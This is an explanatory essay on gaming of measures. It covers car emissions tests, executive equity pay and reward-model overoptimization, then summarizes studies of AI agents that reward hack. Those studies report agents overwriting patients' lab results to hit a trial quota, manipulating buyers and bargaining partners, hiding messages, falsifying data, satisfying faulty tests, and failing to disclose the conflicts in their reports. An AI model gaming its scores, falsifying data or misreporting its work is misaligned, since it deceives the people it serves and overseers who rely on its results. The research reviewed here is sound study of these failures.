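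Carmakers could meet the limit by building more efficient cars. They could also tape over gaps in the test car's bodywork, pump up its tires and use every tolerance in the rules. Much of this was legal, unlike the software that Volkswagen used to cheat on tests for other pollutants.

A car's fuel use on the road is a good audit measure because no tax or fine depended on it. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), the economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee compared official ratings with the fuel that Dutch drivers bought. The gap increased sharply as the policies tightened.

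The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, has made similar comparisons in several countries for its series *From Laboratory to Road*. The 2016 edition put the gap at about 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015, and the 2013 edition put it at about 25 percent in 2011. The table combines these figures with the official averages for new cars, and its last column adds the gap to the official figure.

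| Year | Official emissions (g/km) | Gap | Emissions on the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 9% | 185 |
| 2011 | 136 | 25% | 170 |
| 2015 | 120 | 42% | 170 |

If the gap between official and on-road emissions had stayed at 9 percent, on-road emissions would have fallen by 37 grams between 2001 and 2011. They fell by about 15 grams, so roughly 40 percent of the apparent gain was real. From 2011 to 2015, when fines took effect, official emissions fell by another 16 grams but on-road emissions didn't fall at all. That reduced the real share of the total gain since 2001 to about 27 percent.

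These figures are rough because they come from two editions that use partly different data. If the 2011 gap is off by a few points, the lack of progress after 2011 could be a small gain or loss. Greater efficiency alone doesn't explain how much the gap widened. Air conditioning and headlights use fuel on the road that the test left out, so some gap would exist without any gaming, and it would grow as a percentage as cars became more efficient. But the 15-gram gap of 2001 would have been only about 13 percent of the official figure in 2015, when the actual gap was 42 percent.

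Some of the rest may not be gaming in the ordinary sense. An engine that switches off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long pauses than on a motorway. A carmaker that chooses this technology because the test favors it is like a teacher who drills the kind of question that always comes up, but drivers in city traffic do save fuel. The calculation counts only the savings in the test that drivers didn't get on the road.

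As the stakes rose, engineers also had more time to study the test and had already made the cheapest real improvements. Either could have raised the gaming share even if fines had not increased. In later editions, the gap was 42 percent in 2016 and 39 percent in 2017, and official emissions also stopped falling. By then carmakers may have exploited most of the test's loopholes, just as players in the contest model run out of useful recipes.

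In Reynaert and Sallee's model, car buyers gain on net from gaming. Real fuel-saving technology is expensive, so gaming keeps cars cheaper. Buyers who trust the rating spend more on fuel than they expect, but the lower prices more than make up for this. Gaming doesn't reduce carbon dioxide emissions, though, which was the purpose of the limit.

### Executives and the share price

Companies often pay chief executives in shares and in *options*, the right to buy shares later at a price set today. Both tie an executive's wealth to the share price, which responds to the company's reported profits. She can raise those profits by running the company better or by making the accounts look better.

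Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, studied *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgments beyond those explained by the company's ordinary business. They measured an executive's stakes as her gain from a 1 percent rise in the share price, divided by the sum of that gain and her salary and bonus. Companies with higher ratios used these accruals more. In years when accruals were high, chief executives also exercised unusually many options, and they and other insiders sold a lot of shares, which fits a plan to sell while profits looked good.

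In *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia (2006) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. Misreporting was more common where the value of the chief executive's options depended more on the share price. They found no significant link between misreporting and shares, restricted stock, long-term bonuses, or salary and annual bonus.

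Misreporting puts less of an executive's existing wealth at risk if she holds options rather than shares. Suppose the share price is $50. An executive who owns a share gains $10 if the price rises to $60, but loses $20 if someone exposes the misreporting and the price falls to $30. An executive with an option to buy at $50 gains the same $10 if the price rises, but if it falls she doesn't use the option and avoids the $20 loss.

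Two other studies found no such effect of equity pay. Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that the American securities regulator had accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with companies it hadn't accused. They measured equity incentives in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud. Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, matched executives who worked in similar companies but had different equity incentives. They also found no positive link, and if anything, irregularities were somewhat less frequent where executives had more equity.

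A made-up example shows why matching can matter so much. Suppose 80 of 100 fast-growing companies pay their executives heavily in equity, but only 20 of 100 mature companies do. Suppose also that 10 percent of the fast-growing companies and 2 percent of the mature ones misreport, regardless of how they pay executives. Then 8.4 percent of companies with heavy equity pay will misreport, compared with 3.6 percent of the others. A researcher who ignored growth would conclude that equity pay more than doubles misreporting, although in this example it has no effect. Comparing fast-growing companies only with each other, and mature ones likewise, would remove the difference.

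Matching can also remove part of the effect being studied. If large equity awards encourage executives to chase fast growth, and companies then falsify their accounts to appear to sustain it, growth is part of how pay causes misreporting. Comparing only companies with equal growth will miss that part of the effect. Armstrong and colleagues could match only on factors they could observe, but they also tested how sensitive their results were to unobserved ones.

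The choice of pay measure can change which executives seem to face the highest stakes. Suppose one executive gains $1 million from a 1 percent rise in the share price and earns another $1 million in salary and bonus. A second gains $200,000 from the same rise and earns $100,000 in salary and bonus. Bergstresser and Philippon's ratio divides the gain by the sum of the gain, salary and bonus. It is 0.50 for the first executive and 0.67 for the second, so the second appears to have the stronger incentive, even though the first gains five times as many dollars. The dollar figure better measures how much an executive gains from moving the share price, but the ratio may better measure how much attention she gives it.

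Armstrong, Larcker and two colleagues later partly reconciled the conflicting findings in *The relation between equity incentives and misreporting* (2013). A large shareholding raises both the reward for inflating profits and the risk to the executive's wealth, so a cautious executive may not misreport more. They therefore also measured how much an executive's wealth would increase if the share price became more volatile, an effect that depends mainly on options. This sensitivity to volatility was strongly related to misreporting, and once they accounted for it, sensitivity to the price itself mattered little. The result agrees with Burns and Kedia's finding for options and helps explain why studies that combine shares and options often find no link to misreporting.

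The studies also count different kinds of misconduct. Unusual accruals include many honest judgments, corrected accounts include mistakes, and accusations of fraud include only cases that the regulator found and pursued. Executives with more at stake may hide their misconduct better, so studies of accusations may understate the effect of incentives.

None of these five studies measures how much equity pay improved the way executives ran their companies. Even a well-established link between options and misreporting would therefore show only that the amount of gaming rises. The share of effort that goes to gaming could still fall if the same options led to much better management.

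### Why the responses differ

The economic models suggest three features to compare: how difficult or expensive gaming is, how likely the authorities are to catch and punish it, and how much room there is for real improvement.

| | Cost of gaming | Chance of detection and punishment | Room for real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth weights | Almost none, apart from conscience | Very low in any single case | None |
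| Readmissions | Some risk to the patient | Low, since doctors must use judgment | Some |
| Car emissions | Low compared with a new engine | Low, since much of it was legal | Large at first, then more expensive |
| Executive pay | Auditors and colleagues may object | Uncertain, but the loss can be severe | Hard to measure |

German hospitals had the conditions most favorable to gaming: lying was easy, exposure was unlikely and there was nothing to improve. Yet larger payments had an unclear effect there, partly because manipulation was more common at memorable thresholds than at those that paid well. Calculating stakes from a price list can therefore mislead, since people respond to the rewards they know about.

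Carmakers come closest to the version of the banker model in which the gaming share rises because real effort reaches a ceiling. At first, they had cheap ways both to save fuel and to game the test. As the limit tightened, real savings seem to have become expensive before carmakers ran out of ways to game the test. Hospitals could face the same problem under a larger penalty, once they had prevented the readmissions that better care can easily prevent. The evidence from the actual penalty can't show whether they would.

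The important difference for executives is that those who own more shares lose more if their gaming is exposed. In the model with growing penalties, larger losses don't lower the gaming share unless the chance of detection also rises. But people who fear large losses may hold back more than the model's banker does, as Carla did in the die game when the prize reached $50. Options weaken that restraint because they let an executive keep most of the gain from a higher share price while limiting her loss from a lower one. The evidence links misreporting mainly to options, though a board may describe doubling either an executive's shares or her options as strengthening her incentives.

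## What do overoptimization curves in machine learning show?

Most of the field studies cover only a few levels of reward, and the studies of executives couldn't measure how well anyone ran a company. Machine learning experiments avoid both problems because researchers can optimize for a score harder in small steps and check each result against a second score that they treat as the truth. In many of these experiments, both scores rise at first, and then the second score peaks and falls while the rewarded one keeps rising.

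The pressure doesn't come from money. *Optimization pressure* means how hard a process searches for outputs that score highly, and it takes the place of stakes. The process doesn't have to intend anything for the result to count as gaming. (AI agents that exploit their scores while working on real tasks are a separate subject.)

### Optimizing answers against a score

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, assigns probabilities to possible answers and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its developers want answers that people would prefer, but paying people to judge millions of answers is too expensive. Instead, they ask people to pick the better of two answers in a smaller number of cases, and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The reward model assigns a single number to any pair of question and answer.

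Developers can optimize against that number in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, they generate n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. In *reinforcement learning*, they change the language model in many small steps, each meant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To compare weak and strong optimization, researchers measure how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. The usual yardstick is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If P(x) is the probability of answer x after optimization and Q(x) is its probability before, then

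KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives a divergence of 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3, so reaching a large divergence this way requires sampling a very large number of answers.

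### The true score peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design that later studies have followed. They replaced human judges with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

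With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*: optimizing so hard against the proxy that the true objective suffers. Writing d for √KL and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, they found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α determines how fast true quality rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gains fade and reverse. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the best. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

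Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β·e^(α/β − 1).

The table gives a best-of-n example with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, assuming that the proxy score rises by 1.25 for each unit of d. The last column shows how much of the proxy's gain the gold score doesn't match.

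| Answers per question n | Distance d | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 39% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 3.12 | 1.25 | 60% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 1.16 | 71% |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per question. Ten answers per question give 72 percent of the peak gain. Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses 7 percent of the gain. All of it would be lost at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers per question.

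The unmatched share is an estimate of the gaming share, and it rises from the start, long before true quality peaks. As in the banker model, it includes any damage as well as gains that brought no benefit. In the real experiments, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it well. The unmatched share still clearly rises, because the gold curve bends downward much more than the proxy curve.

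Reinforcement learning can go much further past the peak, because each training step starts from the model that the last one produced. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d reaches 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

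No study of people described so far traces a full curve like this. But the gold score is only a model's estimate of human judgment, as the answers to one question illustrate. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, a tornado highest among 100, and a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado far below the sponge but the pothole slightly above it, which few people would. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

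### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the ways in which a measure can fail. *Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. An answer with a high proxy score probably owes some of it to luck, and its expected gold score is

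proxy score × Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 80 percent. An answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6, and an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3.2. A fifth of the proxy gain is illusory at every level, but more optimization always raises true quality, as in the "same mix" case from the school example. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the falling curves.

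*Extremal Goodhart* can reverse gains in the gold score. It occurs when optimization reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose the training answers ran from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones were usually better. The proxy may then give a very high score to a rambling answer of 3,000 words. A weak search rarely finds such an answer, but a strong one will find and choose it. Gao and colleagues think β mainly captures this effect, while noise explains why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score. They didn't measure the two effects separately, but β was smaller for larger proxies, which fits their interpretation.

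The classification also includes *causal Goodhart*, where a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length can produce padding instead of information. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like noise.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, the system being optimized manipulates the proxy, as Wells Fargo bankers did when they faked deposits. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for this and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. Their results therefore don't cover the kind of gaming closest to deliberate human cheating.

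### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and after more optimization. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, so only β improved with size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

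Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the reward to keep the language model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

Developers can also refresh the proxy. Once the language model's answers have changed, they collect new comparisons of those answers and train a new proxy on them. Suppose k proxies are used in turn, each for a distance of d/k. Every round then earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

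R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit of refreshing is the last term, βd·log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain at d = 2.7 rises from 1.36 with one proxy to 2.30 with two. The peak is also twice as high and occurs at twice the distance. But the formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when k is so large that each round covers almost no distance. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but didn't test it. Refreshing also doesn't reduce the loss from noise, which is part of α.

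Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't overoptimize sooner. It gave better answers before optimization and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The result also doesn't show that stronger optimizers are safe, because the larger model didn't seem to optimize any harder against the proxy.

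### Later tests and remedies

Other researchers have reproduced the pattern. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning with a proxy model with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried using several proxies at once in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Suppose three proxies give one answer scores of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and another answer scores of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The first answer has the higher average, but only because of one high score. A cautious developer can choose the second answer by comparing the lowest scores, or by subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagree.

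Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data, but gave each one different random starting values and a different data order. With either cautious rule, the gold score didn't decline in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the proxies' scores didn't prevent a decline when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With only one proxy, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the gain. But an ensemble can only expose mistakes on which its members disagree, and proxies trained on the same data may make some of the same mistakes.

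*Direct alignment* methods train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on models that summarized Reddit posts. The models' win rate against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting points. Many runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results too, but a simple quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the results don't confirm the formula's exact shape.

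Rafailov and colleagues found that their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less prone to overoptimization than their smallest, with 1 billion. In direct alignment, the language model implicitly serves as its own reward model, so a larger language model is also a larger proxy. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding about language model size.

Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a proxy will withstand optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used reward models to choose between pairs of stories written by a language model. Some reward models chose immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The ones that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained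 with the reward models that chose immediately reached higher peak gold ratings.

In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By the same point in training, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge had reached 542, even though that version was much less accurate on the fixed set. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies that predict comparisons equally well also hold up equally well under optimization. The new results suggest that this isn't true across training methods. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the results don't show that reasoning itself caused the difference. A limited follow-up with another model as the standard was inconclusive.

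### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers are relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

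σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

however cleverly a developer uses the comparisons.

The reasoning resembles that for picking the best of many candidates. On average, the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question, and the data contain no information about the rest. The smaller of these two pools, e^K or 2pM, limits the gain.

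The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37 percent. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n sampling, this means that n should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, because the data contain no further information for a larger search to use.

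The bound alone explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. A developer who used the data perfectly would leave any spare KL budget unused. True quality falls when the developer instead uses that budget to pursue proxy scores that the data don't support.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's highest average gold score for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the results for that proxy don't show which curve is better. For the larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better than log M.

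These results support the claim that extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence for the advice about K, because the fits describe how high the peak is, not where it occurs. The tests also used no human judgments, and they selected from existing answers rather than training a language model.

### When true value collapses

Other researchers have worked out conditions under which strong optimization wipes out all the gains or does worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study measures that leave out something people care about. In their example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their measure includes only the first two. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to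 more than 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The total value is 16, and the measure, which counts only revenue and engagement, is 2. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, all four quantities reach 5, which brings the total to 20 and the measure to 10. If it continues until revenue and engagement are 7 and the others are 1, the total falls back to 16 while the measure rises to 14. When diversity and well-being reach zero, the total and the measure are both 14.1. The measure rose throughout without any faking, because revenue and engagement really did improve.

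The loss is small here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each quantity becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as it grows. The second is that at least one omitted quantity can fall low enough to bring true value below that level.

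They also show two ways to avoid the loss. One is to use an optimizer that leaves the omitted quantities unchanged. The other is for people to keep revising the measure so that it covers whatever matters most at the time, which works if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Like refreshing a proxy, this second method replaces one long optimization with several short ones.

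In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors in the measure instead of omissions from it. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error and ask how common very large errors are. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

Suppose the chance that the proxy score's error exceeds t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A language model can then raise its average proxy score by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 if 1 percent of its answers have errors above 1,000. It can gain the same amount with a divergence of just 0.0003 if one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million. If the chance were e^(−t), a light tail, either approach would require a divergence of about 10.

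When errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, a language model can therefore get an enormous proxy score while almost all its answers stay the same. If true value is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than at the start, and a KL penalty can't rule this out. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound.

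Even when a proxy's errors are light-tailed, stricter selection can make the chosen answers worse if the errors are not independent of true value. In a case that Kwa and colleagues describe, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes errors on ordinary ones, meaning those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are light-tailed, have a standard deviation of 2, and are as often too low as too high. Raising the minimum proxy score from 1 to 3 lowers the average true value of the chosen answers from 0.74 to 0.34, because 97 percent of the answers scoring above 3 are ordinary ones that the proxy overrated.

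Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If 1 percent of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would have been 13 and the average score would have risen by less than 0.03.

If errors are usually light-tailed, they must depend in some way on true value to explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the answers with the largest errors tend to have features that people dislike, such as 3,000 words of rambling. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

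## Do AI agents game more under stronger incentives or with greater capability?

In the overoptimization experiments, a system could raise its score only by producing different text. An AI *agent* is a language model that can also run programs, change files and use other software over many steps. This gives it many more ways to game a score, such as looking up the answer key, editing the tests that grade its work or falsifying the data. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games the score that its developers train it or tell it to maximize.

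People often confuse three kinds of pressure on agents. The first is an incentive stated in the prompt, such as points for each sale, which has had weak and inconsistent effects on gaming. The second is training that rewards high scores, which changes the model itself. Training models to win over an audience has usually increased deception, though often only slightly. The third is a switch to a more capable model, which finds more ways to score well. On some coding tests, newer models cheated far more than older ones, but the newest models largely stopped cheating.

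### A bonus that exists only as text

Unlike a Wells Fargo banker with a bonus, a model can't spend the points it earns, and nothing happens to it if it earns none. An offer of 100 points per sale can still affect the model's behavior by indicating what the user wants. But there is no reason to expect 100 points to have ten times the effect of 10 points, or even a larger effect.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets three conditions for a real incentive: (1) the person in charge can set it and the agent can observe it, (2) it depends on verified results, and (3) it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. Motivational language in a prompt fails the first two. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, it had no detectable effect on agents' success rate (p = 0.62). Changing the resources available to the agents raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100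 percent, at 4.8 times the cost.

The second result doesn't show that the agents were responding to a reward. A banker with a faster computer also serves more customers, whatever his motivation. With only 240 runs, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of the wording. It measured success rather than gaming, and the paper's figures for gaming come from a simulation in which Su specified how agents respond to incentives.

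### Three levels of incentive in six settings

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured gaming directly by testing six models in six environments, with 13,590 scenarios in all. It defined manipulation as distorting, withholding or arranging information in a way that undermines someone else's decision.

They varied the framing of the task, from requiring honesty to permitting manipulation, and set the incentive at three levels. They also varied the difficulty, meaning how much an agent needed to manipulate to succeed. The table shows how strongly manipulation responded to each, as the average absolute slope across the six models. The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

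| Environment | How the agent could manipulate | Framing | Incentive | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstate how much it values a resource | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Debate | Persuade jurors of a false claim | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Village | Live off a common fund without paying in | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Sales | Mislead a buyer about a product | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
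| Committee | Overrate a favored candidate | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |
| Inbox | Hide messages on one topic from the user | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |

The incentive mattered most in bargaining, where two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the values they stated. An agent with a true value of 1, facing one that truthfully stated 100, would get about 1 token if it told the truth and 50 if it claimed 100. The incentive was an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating the value. The middle penalty roughly canceled the gain from lying in the most unequal pairs, and the highest made lying a net loss. At the highest penalty, five of the six models almost stopped lying. The sixth, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed and was the only one that didn't reason before answering.

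In bargaining, the stronger incentive was a penalty for gaming, so it reduced gaming. This shows that most of these models respond to a number that changes which move wins, but not that a larger reward for a high score would make them lie more. The penalty had no effect on the models outside the game, so the only difference between it and a promise of points is that the penalty was part of the game's rules.

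In sales, by contrast, it made almost no difference whether the prompt said that nobody was tracking performance or that each sale earned 10 or 100 points. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stated incentives have no effect unless the task's structure also changes. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. The conclusion relies on comparing incentive slopes between environments, which their own warning about scales rules out. They also class the committee incentive as structural, although it too was only a sentence in the prompt. Finally, the inbox average combines models with different results. The slope was about 0.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, but close to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For Gemini and Grok, the stated incentive had about as much effect as the framing.

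Difficulty had the largest effect in debate, sales and committee work. In an easy sales task, the product was good and the seller had nothing to hide, while in a hard one the product had several serious defects and telling the truth meant losing the sale. The hard task resembles the ceiling in the banker model, where effort shifts to gaming once honest work can't raise the measure any further.

A model's behavior in one environment was also a poor guide to its behavior in others. For each of the first five environments, Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated when the prompt allowed it. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales. Each correlation is rough because it rests on only six models, but the rankings show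 no sign of a general tendency to manipulate that a single test could measure.

### Targets that conflict with rules

Businesses often give agents a performance target along with rules to follow. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which the two conflict. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file were eligible. A model called Minimax-M2.7 gamed the target by deciding that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were faulty and overwriting them, so that all 55 passed the screening.

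Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the result ("we must ensure") and one that said only that reaching the target would be good. Across 12 models, in the pairs where both runs were valid, agents deliberately broke the rules in 34 percent of runs with the demand and 29 percent without it. Grok 4.20 did so more often under the demand (69 percent versus 56 percent), while GPT-5.5 did so less often (18 percent versus 25 percent). Li and colleagues suggest that a blunt demand can trigger refusals that a model learned in training. Every version mentioned a target, so the test didn't measure how often agents break the rules without one.

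The setting made a much larger difference. Agents checking experimental data manipulated it in 67 percent of runs when the task was for a journal submission, but in under 5 percent when nearly the same task was for a grant renewal. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own misconduct, seven of the eleven that had misbehaved called at least 82 percent of it unethical.

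*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared what models say about shortcuts with what they do. When asked how they would handle a dilemma at work, models answering as themselves chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 cases. When told to imagine human impulses such as stress, they chose one in 64 of 700. Each of four steps in pressure, from none up to a threat of shutdown, raised the odds of a shortcut by 40 percent. Together, the four steps multiply the odds by about 3.8, enough to raise a 2 percent rate to about 7 percent. But the steps were different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or repeated criticism, rather than increasing amounts of one kind.

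Pressure had no clear effect on how often agents cheated in an experiment by Ozer and Nti. They gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution had to fail that test. Agents worked under no pressure, after repeated failure or under a threat of shutdown. The two Claude models, made by Anthropic, never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. The differences between pressure levels weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, each level had only 120 runs with models that ever cheated, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

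Adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the specification priority over a contradicting test had a much larger effect than the pressure. With that sentence, no agent cheated in 280 runs, including runs by two further models that had cheated in 69 and 100 percent of their original runs. Some of the earlier cheating may therefore have been a choice between two conflicting instructions. Even so, an honest employee who chose to satisfy the faulty test would have told the manager. In the three models that cheated in the main experiment, the agents recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 95 percent of runs but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27 percent.

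Few studies use enough levels of pressure to trace a curve. *PropensityBench* (2025) has twelve, but the agent receives the message for each level in sequence, so any increase could come from the growing conversation as well as from stronger pressure. Ozer and Nti found that conversation history can change the effect of pressure on impatience, which they measured by asking models to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later. The same sentence about pressure raised impatience 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier answer.

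Agents may learn more from seeing gaming succeed than from a promise of reward. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), some agents saw a record in which a cheat had been accepted, while others started with an empty record. All then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate fell from 70 percent to 39 percent. Most of what the agents had learned was in the conversation, and the model itself hadn't changed.

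### Training models to win an audience

A reward during training changes the model, so its effects carry over into every later conversation, even when the prompt mentions no incentive.

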